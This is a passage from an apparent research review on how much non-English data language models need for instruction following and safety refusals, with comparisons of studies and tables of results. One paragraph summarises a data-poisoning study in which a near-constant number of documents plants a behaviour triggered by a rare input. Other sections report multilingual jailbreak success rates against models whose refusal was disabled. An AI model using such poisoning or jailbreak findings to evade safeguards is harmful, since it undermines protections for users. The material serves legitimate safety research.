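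Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small percentage of levels. Even at 2%, the agents missed the coin far less often. Their standard training set had 100,000 levels, so 2% is still about 2,000 levels.

The score at the zero point of this curve should also be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained only with the coin on the right still reached a moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent reached it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way to the end of the level. The small difference may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

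Later experiments showed that 2% isn't a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried shares from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. In one, a mouse must find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a game about keys and chests, but only about 1% in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

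Abdel Sadek and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why the share of informative levels can matter. Suppose the reward in each level is between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average reward. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse. Adding more levels of both kinds in the same proportion doesn't change that limit. In the dish game, training for much longer made the agent only slightly more robust, although it met more of the informative levels.

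Developers can get around this by choosing levels where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. In the corner game, every version of this method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried worked at a 1% share. The strongest version worked in all three games at every share above zero they tested. It required the best possible score for each level, and a version that estimated this score did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game.

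Variety in the training data can substitute for examples of the exact target. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained on levels where the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% could also reach coins everywhere else. The training set contained no coins in the other 80%, but going to the end no longer always earned the reward. Langosco and colleagues found a similar change less effective in a maze game. They placed cheese at random within a region near one corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

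### Foreign text in English pretraining data

A language model's pretraining data often contains more languages than its developers intended. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, searched six collections of supposedly English text for other languages. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens, less than 1% of its text. One large collection still contained other languages even though its developers had used a classifier to remove them.

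This helps explain why "English" models do surprisingly well in languages they had supposedly never seen. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested models on predicting missing words and labelling parts of speech. For RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, the amount of training text in a language predicted performance better than the language's similarity to English did. The rank correlation between amount of text and performance was about 0.67 for missing words and 0.59 for labelling, where 1 would be a perfect match.

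Blevins and Zettlemoyer concluded that these models do not really perform zero-shot transfer. A model fine-tuned on no examples in a language can still have seen millions of tokens of it in pretraining. The evidence is correlational, because they did not retrain the models without the foreign text. Comparing the models also doesn't settle whether the share or the total amount of foreign text matters. RoBERTa, whose data was 0.78% foreign text, did better than T5, another English model whose data had more foreign text in total but a smaller share (0.22%). T5 also handled some non-Latin scripts badly, which could explain the gap.

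Some stray text pairs a sentence with its translation, which makes it more useful than its token count suggests. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found over 30 million such pairs, across at least 44 languages, in the training data for Google's model PaLM. In small-scale tests, removing these pairs made translation substantially worse, though less so in larger models. *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a broader experiment, in which removing documents that mix languages lowered a standard translation score by 56% but lowered performance on answering questions across languages by less than 10%. Language understanding and reasoning hardly changed. A model may therefore need text that explicitly links languages to translate well, but may still be able to use much of what it learned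 in one language when working in another without such text.

### Scaling laws for many languages

The largest controlled study of multilingual pretraining asks how much text in one language is worth to another. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments on models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They predicted a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text in the target language, from its size and its effective amount of data:

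effective data = target tokens + Σ τᵢ × (tokens in helpful language i) + τ_other × (all other tokens).

Each τ is the value of one token in another language, measured in target-language tokens. Repeated text counts for less with each pass. Suppose a model trains on 1 billion tokens of Swahili and 50 billion of English, and τ for English is 0.02. The English text is then worth another 1 billion Swahili tokens, so the effective total is 2 billion. With 100 billion English tokens, the effective total would be 3 billion, although Swahili's share of the data would fall from about 2% to 1%.

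In this formula, as in Rolf and colleagues' formula, share has no effect of its own. The formula explained 82% of the variation in loss on language mixtures that Longpre and colleagues held out for testing. Without separate values for the most relevant languages, it explained only 66%.

They also estimated how much each of 38 languages helps or hurts each of the others when a model trains on equal amounts of both. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison. On a scale where zero means no effect, pairs that share a script averaged −0.23 and other pairs −0.39, so most of the second language's text was a poor use of a fixed amount of training. The benefit often went only one way, and across all pairs, how much language A helped B barely predicted how much B helped A.

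Adding languages takes up some of a model's limited capacity, but what the model learns from one language also helps it with others. Longpre and colleagues calculated that serving four times as many languages equally well would require a model 1.4 times as large, trained on 2.74 times as much text. Each language's share of the text would then fall by 75%, but its token count would fall by only 32%. Token count is therefore a better guide than share to how much text each language needs, provided the model can grow.

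### When share matters and when count does

Model capacity explains one of the clearest cases in which a data type's share of the training mix matters. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text and tested how many of the biographical facts a model learned. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% or less of the text, but improved quickly above 30%. At 20%, it still learned almost none of the biographies after Gu and colleagues extended training until each had appeared about 3,000 times.

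They attribute this to the limited capacity of small models. Using capacity to store a biography lowers the loss only when that biography appears, while using it for general patterns of language lowers the loss much more often. Below a certain frequency, storing the biography lowers the average loss less than learning more general patterns would, and longer training doesn't change that. Larger models have capacity left over for rarer facts. In one experiment, the necessary frequency was inversely proportional to roughly the 1.15th power of model size, so a model ten times larger could learn facts that appeared about one fourteenth as often.

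Removing some biographies can therefore help. Gu and colleagues kept 56% of a set of 1.28 million biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often, and a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to about 40%.

By contrast, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a nearly constant number of documents was enough to install a behaviour tied to a rare input in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so these documents made up a far smaller share of their data, but this made little difference. The number of examples also mattered much more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models that already worked as assistants.

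The two results are compatible because the models had to learn very different things. A single behaviour takes up far less capacity than hundreds of thousands of unrelated biographies. Ordinary text also contains almost no examples of the rare input, so it does little to train the model to behave differently when that input appears. In the maze games, by contrast, nearly every level rewarded the habit that the rare levels were supposed to correct.

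### What should carry over to fine-tuning

Refusing harmful requests in Thai is more like a single behaviour than a large set of facts, especially for a model that already understands Thai and refuses in English, so limited capacity should matter little. Capacity would matter more if fine-tuning had to teach the model Thai, but models learn languages mainly in pretraining. Longpre and colleagues found that a model that started from multilingual pretraining stayed ahead of one trained from scratch on the target language until both had trained on between 144 and 283 billion tokens of that language. A few thousand fine-tuning examples contain far less text, so the number a model needs should depend strongly on what it learned earlier.

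For the same reason, the numbers from Rolf and colleagues should not carry over. Their formula gives an infinite error when there are no target examples, so it cannot describe zero-shot transfer. They fitted it only to groups with at least 50 examples, or several hundred or more in some datasets, whereas Shaham and colleagues saw gains in instruction following from about 40. The distinction between what a model can learn only from target examples and what it can learn from any example should still hold. A model can learn a refusal rule that applies in every language mostly from examples in any language, but it may need Thai examples to recognise a harmful request phrased in Thai slang.

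More English data should do harm only if it teaches the model something that is wrong for Thai. A request that should be refused in English should also be refused in Thai, so English refusals need not mislead the model. But English examples can teach a model to answer in English whatever the language of the prompt, as InstructGPT often did. Thai's share of the training data may therefore matter more for the language of the reply than for the decision to refuse.

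The maze and CoinRun thresholds come from agents trained from scratch, with no prior knowledge of what a coin was for. A language model's pretraining data includes text about harmful requests in many languages, so the model may favour the general rule from the start. Examples that contradict the narrow rule, such as varied Thai refusals, should still be the most useful.

The fine-tuning result from Souly and colleagues is the closest match, because they worked with assistants and varied the amount of other data directly. It makes the "50 examples" rule from the earlier Thai example more plausible than the "5%" rule. But they studied a response to one distinctive input, while Thai refusals have to cover every kind of harmful request a Thai speaker might make, so the number needed could be much larger, even if adding English data barely changes it. The order of training may also matter, because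 in one of their pretraining experiments the behaviour slowly weakened when training continued on ordinary text alone. A developer who teaches Thai refusals first and then trains only on English chat may therefore lose some of the effect.

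## How much non-English data instruction-following needs

Shaham and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this question. They tuned PaLM 2-S, the small version of Google's PaLM 2, on examples that resemble ordinary chatbot use, such as "How to keep a dog hydrated?" They took 1,000 of their 4,640 English examples from LIMA, a carefully selected set of questions and answers, and 3,640 from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. They used Google Translate to translate the examples into 11 other languages, ranging from Spanish and Italian to Hindi, Estonian and Swahili.

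PaLM 2 and the other models in the early studies are now several generations old. Their exact scores matter less than whether the same patterns appear in newer models, and some of the patterns do not.

### What a score of 50 means

For each language, Shaham and colleagues tuned a reference model on the full training set in that language. They then gave 617 prompts to both the reference model and the model they were testing, and a larger model, PaLM 2-L, picked the better answer to each. PaLM 2-L compared each pair twice, in opposite orders. An answer picked both times earned one point, and if the picks differed, each answer earned half a point. The tested model's score is its average points per prompt, as a percentage, so a model that wins on 185 prompts, ties on 185 and loses on 247 scores 45.

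A model that scores 50 in Swahili therefore does as well as one tuned on 4,640 Swahili examples. This standard is demanding but relative. If PaLM 2 writes poor Swahili, a score of 50 may mean that both models give poor answers.

Native speakers of four languages checked the choices made by the judge, PaLM 2-L. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, its agreement with them ranged from 75 in Hebrew to 79.5 in English, while agreement between two people ranged from 79 to 85. The judge is therefore only slightly less reliable than a person. Bias toward its own model family also can't affect the comparison, because both answers always come from PaLM 2-S.

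### From no examples to forty

Shaham and colleagues first tuned 12 models on one language each. All of them could follow instructions to some extent in the other 11 languages. The model tuned on English had the highest average score and the one tuned on Hindi had the lowest, but even the Hindi model scored above 30 in nine of the other languages. Zero-shot transfer was therefore substantial even before they added more languages to the tuning data.

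They then swapped some of the English examples for translated ones. At the lowest setting, 1% of the examples were translated, which gave each of the 11 other languages only three or four examples, or about 40 in total. This was enough to raise scores in those languages substantially. At the highest setting, the data was split evenly among all 12 languages, with about 390 examples in each. The resulting model matched or beat the language's own reference model in eight of the 12 languages, although each reference model had 12 times as many examples in its language. English scores fell as the number of English examples decreased.

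The figure of 40 understates how much the model trained on these examples. Training ran for 2,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 58 passes through the data, so the model could have processed the 40 examples some 2,300 times in total, slightly more than once per step. The true number may be lower, because Shaham and colleagues kept the best version from each run, which may have come from an earlier step. If a developer instead added 40 examples to a set of 100,000 and went through it once, the model would process them only 40 times in total.

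A second version of the experiment used only six languages for tuning: English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili. At the 1% setting, each of the five non-English languages had about eight examples. Scores rose quickly in those five, but they also rose in Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, which had no examples. The number or share of Hindi examples can't explain the gain in Hindi, but the gain would make sense if the model had learned that the language of a request is irrelevant.

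### Two, three or four languages

The experiment with one to six training languages and a fixed total amount of training data tests the effect of variety more directly. The average score on the six languages left out of tuning rose with each additional training language up to four, where it was close to 50. Adding more languages did not seem to help.

The order in which they added languages makes this result harder to interpret. They used three orders, starting with Finnish, Swahili and Italian respectively. English was the best single language for transfer, but it was in none of the one-language sets. It was in one of the three two-language sets, two of the three-language sets and all of the four-language sets. Some of the apparent benefit of variety could therefore come from including English, especially since the scores levelled off at four languages, when every set included it.

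Another of their experiments suggests that variety does help, at least when a second language is added. They divided the 12 languages into six pairs and tuned a model on each pair, with half the examples in each language. These models did better on the other ten languages than models tuned on either language alone. One pair was English and Spanish, so adding a second language helped even when the first was English.

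### Does it matter which languages?

Shaham and colleagues tested five Slavic languages and found no clear link between how similar two languages are and how much tuning on one helps the other. Tuning on Croatian or Czech, which use the Latin alphabet, helped Russian more than tuning on Serbian, which shares Russian's Cyrillic alphabet. Slovak and Czech speakers can largely understand each other, yet tuning on Slovak helped Czech less than tuning on the other languages did.

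They also compared each language's share of PaLM 2's pretraining data with how well tuning on that language transferred to others. The correlation was only 0.22, but it was calculated from just 11 languages, excluding English. With so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible.

This correlation also concerns the language of the tuning data, not the user's language. A model might learn to follow instructions equally well from Finnish or Russian examples and still be unable to help a user whose language it barely knows. The scoring method makes this failure hard to see because the reference model has the same gaps in its pretraining.

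In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich tuned the English-centred Llama 2 and found that two or three languages in the tuning data were both necessary and sufficient for good transfer across languages. The amount of a language in Llama 2's pretraining data limited the model's performance in that language.

### Replying in the user's language

Unlike InstructGPT, PaLM 2 nearly always replied in the user's language, even when it was tuned only on another language. Shaham and colleagues checked 240 of these replies by hand, 20 in each language, and all but one were in the language of the prompt. PaLM 2 therefore needed no tuning examples in the user's language to reply in it.

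Kew and colleagues found that Llama 2 needed some multilingual data in its tuning. The data mattered most for open-ended tasks such as chat, in which the reply has to match the language of the request, and less for highly structured tasks such as classification, where the model writes little text.

Replies in the wrong language can also distort measurements of helpfulness. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, asked GPT-3.5 to rate answers from 1 to 3 and to consider whether they were in the language of the question. It sometimes gave high marks to answers in the wrong language anyway, so Chen and colleagues used a separate program to identify the language and gave a score of zero when it was wrong. Models tuned only on English lost far more from this correction than the others did, which means that many of their answers were reasonable but in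 the wrong language.

Chen and colleagues also asked how a developer should divide a fixed number of training examples among languages. They started with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 requests and answers generated by a stronger model, and translated it into eight languages. They trained some models on all 52,000 English examples and others on 52,000 examples drawn at random from all nine languages, or about 5,800 per language. The English-only models did reasonably well in Spanish and French but usually very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. The mixed models were much more reliable, and in some languages they matched models tuned on 52,000 examples in that language alone.

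More multilingual data sometimes gave worse results. On Bengali and Norwegian, which were not in the training data, models tuned on the 52,000 mixed examples beat those tuned on the full set of about 470,000. Both sets covered the same nine languages. Chen and colleagues suggest that models can overfit to the languages in their tuning data. This evidence is weaker than their results on the languages that were in the training data, because there were only 50 test prompts per language and scores in Norwegian were low.

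### When English alone is enough

Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about English-only tuning in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*. They tuned Llama 2 on English examples and tested it in French, Portuguese and Russian. The model rarely replied in the wrong language, as long as they chose the right *learning rate*, which sets how much the model's weights change at each step.

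Chirkova and Nikoulina found that, with full fine-tuning, a learning rate of 0.00001 worked well for nearly all their models. At a tenth of that rate, some answers did not address the request. At ten times that rate, the models overfitted to English, replied in the wrong language more often and mixed languages within an answer. A developer who looked only at English results might not notice the problem. Chirkova and Nikoulina say their findings contradict the conclusion of Chen and colleagues, although differences in the base models and languages may also contribute to the disagreement.

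Llama 2's pretraining data probably included all three test languages, since each has plenty of text online and the data contained the kind of stray non-English text that Blevins and Zettlemoyer found.

The amount of English data may also matter. Chirkova and Nikoulina compared Dolly, which has 15,000 crowdsourced examples, with LIMA, which has 1,000. The two sets gave similar results in English, but the model tuned on LIMA was much worse in the other languages and often replied in the wrong one. None of the learning rates they tried fixed this. The sets differ in style as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Still, it suggests that a dataset can be large enough to teach a behaviour in English but too small for the behaviour to carry over to other languages.

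### Language, helpfulness and facts

Chirkova and Nikoulina had fluent speakers rate each answer from 0 to 2 on several qualities. The table shows the average ratings in French, Portuguese and Russian for three versions of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Tuning data | Right language | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA, 1,000 English examples | 1.27 | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| Dolly, 15,000 English examples | 1.87 | 1.35 | 1.46 |
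| Dolly plus translations into the three languages | 1.96 | 1.09 | 1.24 |

In English, the model tuned on the original Dolly data scored 2.00 for language, 1.77 for helpfulness and 1.80 for factual accuracy, so most of its drop in other languages was in helpfulness and accuracy. Adding the translated data almost eliminated replies in the wrong language, but factual accuracy did not improve and the helpfulness rating fell. These ratings cover only 30 prompts per language, so the fall may be partly chance. GPT-3.5 rated answers to a larger set of 113 prompts and also rated the translated-data model lower for helpfulness, at 1.57 compared with 1.72.

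Low accuracy had more to do with gaps in the model's knowledge than with trouble understanding requests. When Chirkova and Nikoulina asked for the rules of sports popular in the United States, the model explained them well in English but often made them up in other languages. It also made more calculation errors in other languages. Yet when they added requirements such as a scientific style or a particular number of items, the model met them in 65% of cases in Russian and 62% in English.

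A model can learn what a helpful answer looks like in French from a few thousand conversations, but they contain few of the facts French users will ask about. The model has to recall those facts from pretraining, much of which was in English. This may be why none of the changes Chirkova and Nikoulina made improved accuracy, including the use of a 7-billion-parameter base model with extra pretraining in ten languages.

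In the same study, GPT-3.5, used as an automatic judge, gave the LIMA model 1.52 for helpfulness outside English, while people gave it 0.94. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute the difference to the model's long answers, which GPT-3.5 tends to favour. Relying on GPT-3.5 alone would have made English-only tuning on 1,000 examples look much more successful than it was.

### Newer open models

Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, ran a more informative experiment on newer models. They kept 10,000 English examples in every training set and added between zero and 5,000 examples in each of four other languages (Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese). They also tested the models in Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, for which they had included no tuning examples. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and any answer in the wrong language automatically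 got a 1.

Two of the models came from Aya 23, a family Cohere built for multilingual use. The third was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had less multilingual pretraining. The table gives the average rating across the seven non-English languages, calculated from the published scores for each language.

| Examples in each of the four languages | Aya 23 7B | Aya 23 35B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
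| 0 | 3.56 | 4.22 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 4.28 | 2.39 |
| 200 | 3.65 | 4.32 | 2.79 |
| 400 | 3.84 | 4.28 | 2.49 |
| 800 | 3.78 | 4.22 | 2.84 |
| 5,000 | 3.76 | 4.27 | 2.79 |

After English-only tuning, the large Aya model had almost nothing to gain from non-English examples. The small Aya model's non-English rating rose from 85% of its English rating to 92% with about 400 examples per language, or 1,600 in total, and then stopped improving. Llama started at 57% and reached only 69% with 5,000 examples per language. Its Arabic rating rose from 1.44 to 1.71.

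With 100 examples per language, each model had 400 non-English examples, or 3.8% of the data. Llama's average barely changed, whereas PaLM 2 had improved clearly with 40 non-English examples, or 1% of its data. Neither number therefore works as a general rule for instruction following. The base model matters more than either, although the two studies also differ in their scoring and in how often the models saw each example.

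It is uncertain exactly where the curves level off. Shimabucoro and colleagues published three sets of results for Aya 7B tuned on the same 10,000 English examples, the starting point for three different experiments. The non-English averages were 3.56, 3.64 and 3.67. Chance differences of about 0.1 are large compared with the total gain of 0.28, so the data can show that a few hundred examples per language are roughly enough for this model, but not whether 400 are better than 200.

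These results support Shaham and colleagues' finding that the benefit extends to languages with no examples. When Aya 7B had 400 examples in each of the four training languages, its average rating rose by 0.29 in those languages and by 0.27 in Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which had none. A gap between the two groups remained. It probably reflects differences in how well the model knew the languages beforehand, because it was already there after English-only tuning, when neither group had any examples. Shimabucoro and colleagues emphasise the gap and see it as a possible limit of transfer.

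The choice of languages mattered more for Aya 7B than for PaLM 2. When Shimabucoro and colleagues added only Spanish and French examples, Aya 7B did not improve in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. When they added only Japanese and Chinese, it improved in all four, though it still had no examples in Arabic or Korean. The benefit may come from the variety of scripts. It may also come from practice in languages the model knew less well, since the languages with non-Latin scripts started with lower ratings.

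### Mathematics and larger requirements

Correctness sometimes improves with more tuning data. Shimabucoro and colleagues also tuned the models on worked solutions to mathematical problems. Aya 7B needed about 13 times as many multilingual examples to peak in mathematics as in instruction following, although most of the gain came from the first 400 per language. The gap to English narrowed by 22.7 percentage points in mathematics and 6.8 in instruction following. The 35B model again levelled off at 200–400 examples per language.

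A method for solving problems, unlike missing facts about a sport, can be learned from examples and used on new problems. Learning it also seems to depend less on which languages are in the data. The small model's best average accuracy was 37.4% after training on English, Spanish and French, 36.6% after training on English, Japanese and Chinese, and 38.4% after training on all five languages with 10,000 more examples.

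Developers usually train a model on many tasks together, which can change these figures. When Shimabucoro and colleagues combined instruction following, summarisation and mathematics, the small model's best mathematics score fell by 8%, and its progress became erratic as they added data. The 35B model did as well as before with 11,000 mathematics examples instead of 18,000.

A small instruction dataset may not be enough, even for a multilingual base model. *Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter multilingual model needed a large one. This is evidence against the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that tuning mostly teaches it how to style its answers. The study also found that tuning on the same content in several languages instead of one improved instruction following across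 languages by up to 9.9%.

### Languages with little text

Most of the languages in these experiments have a lot of text online. Even Swahili, probably the hardest case for Shaham and colleagues, was among the 50 most common languages in PaLM 2's pretraining data. Their test prompts were also translated from English, so they may not reflect how Swahili speakers phrase requests or what they ask about.

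In a language with much less training text, a model may have trouble understanding the request, writing the answer, or both. *MaXIFE* (2025) provides some evidence of the first problem in two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their Kyrgyz scores nearly doubled when the question and instructions were in English but the response still had to be in Kyrgyz. The same change made little difference in French and Italian. The models could evidently write more useful Kyrgyz than they did when asked in Kyrgyz, so examples that teach them to apply skills they already have to Kyrgyz requests might help.

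The second problem is harder to fix with a small dataset. *LuxInstruct* (2025) studies instruction following in Luxembourgish, but among the mid-sized open models it tested, only the 12B and 27B versions of Google's Gemma 3 wrote the language reasonably well. The other models would first have to learn Luxembourgish.

LuxInstruct tested the two Gemma models by placing four or eight examples in the prompt, without changing the models' weights. Examples with instructions in other languages and answers in Luxembourgish worked better than examples entirely in Luxembourgish. If the same is true of fine-tuning, developers could use existing English, French or German instructions and would need only the answers in the low-resource language. However, the test had only 50 instructions, and three other language models judged the results.

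### Reasoning models

Models that reason before answering often go through a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Unless developers also reward the model for using the user's language, it may do better by working in the language it knows best. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes such pressures under GRPO, a common method for this kind of training, and notes that the earlier experiments did not test whether the effects of a small amount of multilingual tuning would survive it. A few dozen examples may be enough to teach a model to reply in the user's language, only for thousands of later training steps to weaken that behavior, so a developer would need to measure the reply language again after the final stage.

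## How much non-English data refusal needs

Some pretrained models need no examples in a new language to follow instructions in it, while others still improve after several hundred. The number needed for refusal is less certain, because researchers have rarely varied how many refusal examples they train on in a single language. Most compare a model trained only on English with one trained on many languages, or test languages that they left out of training.

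*Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) found that preference training in English also made models write less toxic text in other languages. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024), however, found that safety training helped low-resource languages much less than high-resource ones, and suggested that pretraining was the bottleneck. The two findings are compatible if models learn to avoid toxic wording in a low-resource language more easily than they learn to recognise harmful requests in it.

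Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, collected harmful prompts written by people in eight languages and trained models with different proportions of safety examples in the whole training set. That proportion covers all languages together, so the experiment doesn't show how many Thai or Swahili refusals a model needs.

### Retraining models that no longer refuse

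Krasnodębska and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They took the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 with refusal disabled and retrained each on four sets of data. The first set was in English only. The second covered six high-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese). The third added Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian to those six, and the fourth was the third without English. Each set had 2,889 pairs per language.

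Language models wrote the harmful requests separately in each language, so the sets cover the same topics but are not translations of one another. The test contained 1,400 new requests per language, with the same 14 categories of harm and the same ten styles (such as role play and slang) as the training data. The table gives the average attack success rate, in per cent, for the six high-resource and six lower-resource languages.

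| Training set | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal disabled) | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

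For the 8B model, English data was enough to restore most of the refusal behaviour in every language. It cut average attack success across the 12 languages from 59.4% to 2.5%, compared with 3.5% for the full set. The full set did worse than English alone in the lower-resource languages, although it contained 2,889 pairs in each of them. But the four averages are within 1.4 points and each comes from a single training run, so their order may be due to chance.

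The 70B model benefited much more from training on the other languages. Its average attack success rate was 5.1% after English-only training and 0.5% after training on all 12 languages. Most of the failures after English-only training were in a few languages, including Slovenian (19.8%) and Slovak (13.5%). Those two rates fell to 11.1% and 5.8% after training on the six high-resource languages, and to 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all 12.

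Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training cannot ensure safety in other languages, and that the balanced 12-language set gave the lowest attack success for both models. The 70B results support both claims, but the second is wrong for the 8B model, where the balanced set had the highest average attack success of the four sets. English-only training also brought the 8B model's average below the 10.3% that Meta's original release scored on the same test. Whether English-only training was sufficient therefore depends on the model and on how many failures a developer will accept.

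Other studies find that the result depends on the model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that safety training on high-resource languages alone left Google's Gemma 2 9B with a 1.2% attack success rate on AdvBench-x, a multilingual set of harmful requests. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B was 5.9% on the same set and 23.4% on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. An earlier study, *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), found that attack success was lowest and most consistent when the training data also included lower-resource languages.

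### More languages or more data

The 70B model's improvement might still have come from the twelvefold increase in data rather than the extra languages. The published settings suggest that it received only about 180 weight updates in its English-only run and about 2,200 in its 12-language run. The 8B model probably received about 360 updates on the English data, because it was trained on half as many chips and so processed fewer pairs per update.

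The 70B model still learned to refuse in English, where attack success fell to 0.05%. Longer training on the same data could hardly have lowered that rate, but it might have helped refusal spread to Slovenian. A run with 34,668 English pairs would have tested this, but Krasnodębska and colleagues did not include one.

Training on six high-resource languages used six times as much data as training on English alone, with no lower-resource examples, and cut the 70B model's attack success in the lower-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%. Doubling the data by adding lower-resource examples cut it further, to 0.8%. This second increase was proportionally much smaller but removed most of the remaining failures, so the examples in the target languages probably helped beyond simply adding more data.

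One result doesn't fit this pattern. When Krasnodębska and colleagues removed only the English pairs from the full set, the 70B model's attack success rate in Polish rose from 0.6% to 8.3%, even though it still trained on 2,889 Polish pairs. The gap is too large to be explained by which 1,400 test requests happened to be chosen. Either the English pairs were helping with Polish, or separate training runs can differ by several points.

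A model learning to refuse for the first time might need more examples than these two did, because disabling their refusal removed only one direction from their internal activity and may have left much of Meta's safety training intact. But the 8B model may also have learned something new from the English pairs. In the six lower-resource languages, attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time against Meta's original model and 3.3% of the time after English-only retraining. The training requests used the same styles as the test requests, so the model could have learned in English to recognise role play or invented authority as a sign of an attack. That would help in Latvian too, but might help less against other kinds of attack.

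### Refusals in the wrong language

The attack success rates don't show whether users could read the refusals. Before retraining, the 8B model replied in the language of the request 91% of the time. After English-only training, that fell to 69% overall and 23% for Slovak requests.

Training on more languages didn't stop the model from replying in the wrong language. The model trained on all 12 languages replied in the right one 68% of the time. Its rate in Slovak improved to 63%, but it answered only 22% of French requests in French, compared with 95% after English-only training. The 70B model almost always replied in the right language, whichever set it was trained on.

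Answering in the wrong language may even have made the 8B model's answers safer. Krasnodębska and colleagues suggest that making a small model keep to the user's language can reduce safety, and their results for the six lower-resource languages fit this. In five of them, the 12-language model used the right language more often than the English-only model and also gave more harmful answers. In the sixth, Slovenian, the two models were almost equal on both measures.

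Some developers may accept refusals in English, because even a short one withholds the harmful information. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B had an attack success rate of about 1% on the same test, and it nearly always refused with the same English sentence. By contrast, Shaham and colleagues would have counted an English answer to a harmless Swahili question as a clear failure of helpfulness.

### One training language at a time

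Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model separately on each language. These runs give a cleaner comparison than the four mixed sets because each run used about the same amount of data. The table gives attack success in per cent for some of the runs, with averages calculated from the published rates.

| Training language | Average over 12 languages | In the training language | In that language after English-only training |
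|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| French | 3.5 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| German | 5.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Polish | 8.1 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Slovenian | 10.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Portuguese | 11.5 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Lithuanian | 15.1 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Latvian | 20.8 | 8.1 | 6.2 |

Refusal transferred from every language to the others to some degree. Even the Latvian pairs, which transferred worst, reduced average attack success from 59.4% to 20.8%. English transferred best, followed by French.

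The last two columns show results for target shares of 100% and zero. In seven of the 11 other languages, the model refused more reliably after training on English than after training on the language itself. For Latvian, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time after training on 2,889 English pairs and 8.1% of the time after training on 2,889 Latvian pairs. Replacing English examples with target-language examples therefore gave no consistent benefit in this model.

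Data quality may explain part of English's advantage. When a researcher checked 100 pairs in each language, the answer marked as worse was dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones. Many Latvian pairs therefore trained the model to prefer a refusal to a harmless answer. But the figure for French was also 63, and French transferred almost as well as English, so other causes must matter too. The model probably understood French better than Latvian.

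For the model that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested, training on a language it already handled well was more useful than training on one related to the target. They do report better transfer between related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. After training on Spanish, only 1.9% of attacks in Portuguese succeeded, and after training on Portuguese, 2.1% of attacks in Spanish did. After training on English, the rate was 0.4% in both languages. Lithuanian and Latvian are also closely related, but after training on one, between 14% and 18% of attacks in the other succeeded.

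### Sixteen languages left out of training

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested zero-shot transfer on a much wider range of languages. It trained models to refuse in 44 languages and tested them in 60.

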